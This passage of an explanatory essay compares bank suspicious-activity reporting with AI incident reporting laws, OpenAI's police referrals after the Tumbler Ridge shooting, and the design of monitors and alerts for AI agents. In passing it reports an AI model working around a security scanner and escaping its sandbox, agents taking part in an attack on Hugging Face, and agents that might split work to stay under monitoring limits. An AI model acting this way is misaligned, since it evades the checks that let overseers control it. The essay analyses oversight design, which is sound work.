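| RAISE Act | Similar incidents, possibly including suspected ones | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
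| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The New York fines are the ones eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported when Hochul signed the law. California's fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

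These laws share the imbalance that Takáts described in banking. California fines a large developer for failing to report, but not for reporting in good faith something that turns out to be harmless. Larger fines encourage more needless reports. A developer that fears only the fine will report a doubtful incident if the fine times the chance of paying it exceeds the cost of reporting. Suppose a report costs 100,000 dollars or euros in lawyers, staff time and unwelcome attention. Under SB 53, the developer would report if it saw more than a 10% chance of the maximum fine. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe the EU €300 million, so it would report if it saw more than about a 0.03% chance of that fine.

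By this reasoning, the EU's rule is more likely to produce defensive reports, and California's is more likely to leave real incidents unreported. But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and a developer may fear a scandal over a concealed incident more than any penalty.

SB 53's narrow definition also excludes most near misses. OpenAI's long-running model openly worked around a security scanner and, on another task, broke out of its sandbox. Nobody was hurt, and a lawyer could easily argue that neither act showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A bank with equally strong grounds for suspicion would have to file a SAR. California will therefore probably receive few reports and learn little about the failures that come before a disaster.

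There are so few reports that someone can read them all. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report from a frontier developer. Anyone else may also submit a report, but the office can choose whether to review it. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, which reduces the reputational risk of reporting but also keeps outsiders from checking what developers reported. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary, which should at least show whether developers are reporting anything.

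### OpenAI's police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

Defensive filing is a more realistic danger when an AI company reports its users. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after an automated system flagged her descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged managers to call the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided against it. At the time, OpenAI referred a user only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026).

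Unlike the bank in Takáts's model, OpenAI considered the harm a false alarm could do. The company said it weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that a needless police visit could cause them and their families, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The shooting made the harm from a missed case far more visible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reported. British Columbia, survivors and victims' families are suing the company. Some of the lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead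 of safety* (2026).

Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. A conversation may now justify a referral even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The change was not entirely a response to the shooting, since the company had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria several months before the letter. But O'Leary promised further work on the criteria because of the shooting.

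OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process that resembles a bank's. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a smaller number of cases receive a deeper investigation. Messages that look harmless one at a time can form a worrying pattern, so OpenAI looks across conversations, much as a bank adds up deposits. Unlike the landscaper, who doesn't know about the SAR filed on him, a banned user can appeal.

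OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and credited them with disrupting violent plots, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not give a figure for earlier quarters or disclose how many referrals led to arrests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals or lowered their quality.

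Two hundred referrals is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but most of them could still be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 million people use the service and 100 of them are planning an attack. OpenAI identifies half of the attackers and wrongly refers one user in a million. It then sends the police 50 correct referrals and 300 wrong ones, so only one referral in seven is right despite the low error rate.

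A wrong referral can do far more harm than a needless CTR. In one case that Rijo describes, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet. The referral may have saved the child's life. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, OpenAI had the complete log but shared only part of it, and the missing replies could have shown whether he was describing a plan or inventing a story.

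It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved at Tumbler Ridge. 444 reported that police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A referral might have added little, or it might have changed how officers saw someone they already knew, as bank reports often do.

*Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) argues that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would swamp the police and threaten privacy, but that nobody can check a threshold a company sets in private. Canada's proposed digital safety law, Bill C-34, would require AI companies to act against chatbots that encourage violence and to set up crisis procedures, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in late September. Until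 lawmakers set a standard, the main pressure on OpenAI comes from lawsuits over a case it did not report, which push it to report more.

### Child-abuse tips and overloaded police

Online platforms in the United States already report some users in bulk. They must report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI alone sent 126,597 reports from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 a day, compared with about two police referrals a day over violence.

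These tips show that volume can overwhelm police even when filers are not protecting themselves with doubtful reports. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society. Officers said they could not keep up, even though sharing this material is itself a crime, unlike depositing cash. Many interviewees also called the system enormously valuable and wanted to preserve it. Investigators and bankers disagree about SARs along similar lines, but here the same people often held both views. The interviews can't show how many serious cases officers missed because of the volume.

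Some of the report volume comes from how platforms count. OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up reports separately. Agent monitoring could easily produce the same duplication. If a monitor had raised an alert for each of the 429 messages the agents signed on July 13 during the attack on Hugging Face, its reviewers would have had 429 cases instead of one. Grouping alerts by incident saves reviewers' time without discarding any information.

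The form for these tips also lets a platform mark whether its staff viewed the file and whether the image may be a meme, which could help an officer decide what to open first. A SAR has no equivalent box for a filer who has serious doubts. An alert about an agent could record whether a person or only a model had reviewed it, and how confident the reviewer was.

### Six ways to keep alerts useful

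Banks and governments have tried some of the remedies for excessive reporting, and AI companies have tried others.

| Design choice | In bank reporting | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review budget, with the worst alerts first | Germany sorted reports by risk but had no fixed budget | Anthropic sends about 50 top-priority cases a week to people |
| A cost for useless alerts | Takáts proposed a fee | The company already bears most of the cost |
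| Random checks of what the monitor let through | FinCEN faulted AmSouth's auditors for not sampling for missed reports | Proposed |
| Pausing or undoing an action | Banks can close accounts, usually too late | Claude Code and OpenAI's monitor pause or block |
| Limits scaled to the task | FinCEN lowered the cash limit near the border | Proposed |
| Published precision | The Dutch unit published the share of reports it judged suspicious | Anthropic published error rates for auto mode |

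With a **review budget**, a company decides how many alerts its staff can read properly, and software ranks the alerts so that staff read the most serious first. Suppose a monitor raises 1,090 alerts a day, of which 90 correctly flag harmful runs, and reviewers have time for 200. In random order, they would see about 17 of the harmful runs. If the ranking puts 60 of the 90 in the top 200, they see all 60, and 30% of the alerts they read are correct. Another thousand weak alerts at the bottom of the list would take none of their time, so ranking directly addresses the problem of crying wolf, in which weak alerts hide the serious ones.

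Sorting alone is not enough because staff may still be unable to read everything marked as relevant, as Germany's backlog showed. A review budget limits how much they have to read. But a company can set a small budget to save money, so it should also measure how many planted test runs fall below the cutoff.

**Fees for useless alerts.** Takáts's reporting fee was meant for banks, whose needless reports burden others. An AI company has less need for such a fee internally, and the danger there may be too little monitoring. Users who tire of interruptions switch the monitor off or write rules that approve almost everything. A fee on incident reports to the government would be even worse, since developers already have reasons not to report.

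Police referrals are different, because the company's mistakes harm the user and the police. But charging the company a fee for referrals might discourage one that would have saved lives. The police could instead tell OpenAI what came of each case. FinCEN can't do this for 4.8 million SARs a year, but the agencies involved could manage it for 200 referrals a quarter, at least in cases that don't depend on secrecy.

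Reviewers who read only flagged runs never learn what the monitor misses. They could also read a random sample of unflagged runs, which works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. A fault that occurs in one run in 100 will turn up about ten times in a sample of 1,000. But if the monitor misses ten harmful runs among a million unflagged ones, reviewers would have to read about 259,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. For rare harm, it is more practical to test the monitor on known and invented dangerous cases, which is how Anthropic measured its published miss rates for auto mode.

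Random checks are more efficient if reviewers sample more heavily from runs that stopped just short of a limit. An agent that can see its limit might split a job among several runs to stay under it, as some bank customers split deposits. If the limit is 1,000 records and many more runs end at 990 than at 1,010, the company should investigate.

Pausing an AI agent for review after a false alarm delays a harmless run, whereas a mistaken SAR puts an honest customer's name in a government database for years. A pause makes sense when the chance that the alert is right, multiplied by the damage prevented, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm from the delay. If 8.3% of alerts are right, the damage prevented must be at least about 11 times the harm from the delay. If 0.9% are right, it must be at least about 110 times. Deleting a customer database would easily do enough damage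 to justify a pause in either case, but overwriting a draft document would not.

If a company keeps a backup, it can let the agent continue and undo the damage later. About one tool call in 125 appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study, so a person supervising an agent that made 45 calls an hour would have to approve an irreversible action about every three hours. Anthropic's testers responded badly to prompts for every command, and less frequent prompts should give people more time to think.

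Pausing has the strongest evidence of these six remedies, since auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Pausing works less well on people than on agents. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but she had a second one, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

**Scaled limits.** The cash rule's limit has gone out of date. A company can avoid this with an agent's limit by setting it from past runs of the same kind of task. It could set the limit so that about 1% of honest runs cross it, whether the task takes an hour or a week. The company would have to keep updating the limit, and if its agents all gradually became more careless, the limit would rise with them. A separate fixed cap on irreversible actions would guard against that.

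The agent could also estimate the total when it proposes a plan. Users evidently read many of Claude Code's plans, and a line such as "about 500 deletions" would give them something definite to check. But the estimate would come from the agent being supervised, and if it asked for permission to delete 50,000 records and the user didn't notice, the estimate would defeat its purpose.

Outsiders can't judge a monitor by the number of alerts it raises. Precision, the share of alerts that prove correct, is more informative, but a company can raise it by flagging only the obvious cases. Suppose 100 harmful runs occur. A monitor that flags 10 runs, 9 of them harmful, has a precision of 90%. Another that flags 200 runs, 80 of them harmful, has a precision of only 40% but catches almost nine times as many harmful runs. A company therefore needs to publish precision together with the share of planted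 test cases that the monitor caught.

For agents, Anthropic's figures on auto mode come closest to this. For police referrals, OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or how many were mistaken. The drafters of the Dutch rules in 2005 had a financial intelligence unit that judged the reports it received. OpenAI would have to ask the police to judge its referrals or judge them itself.
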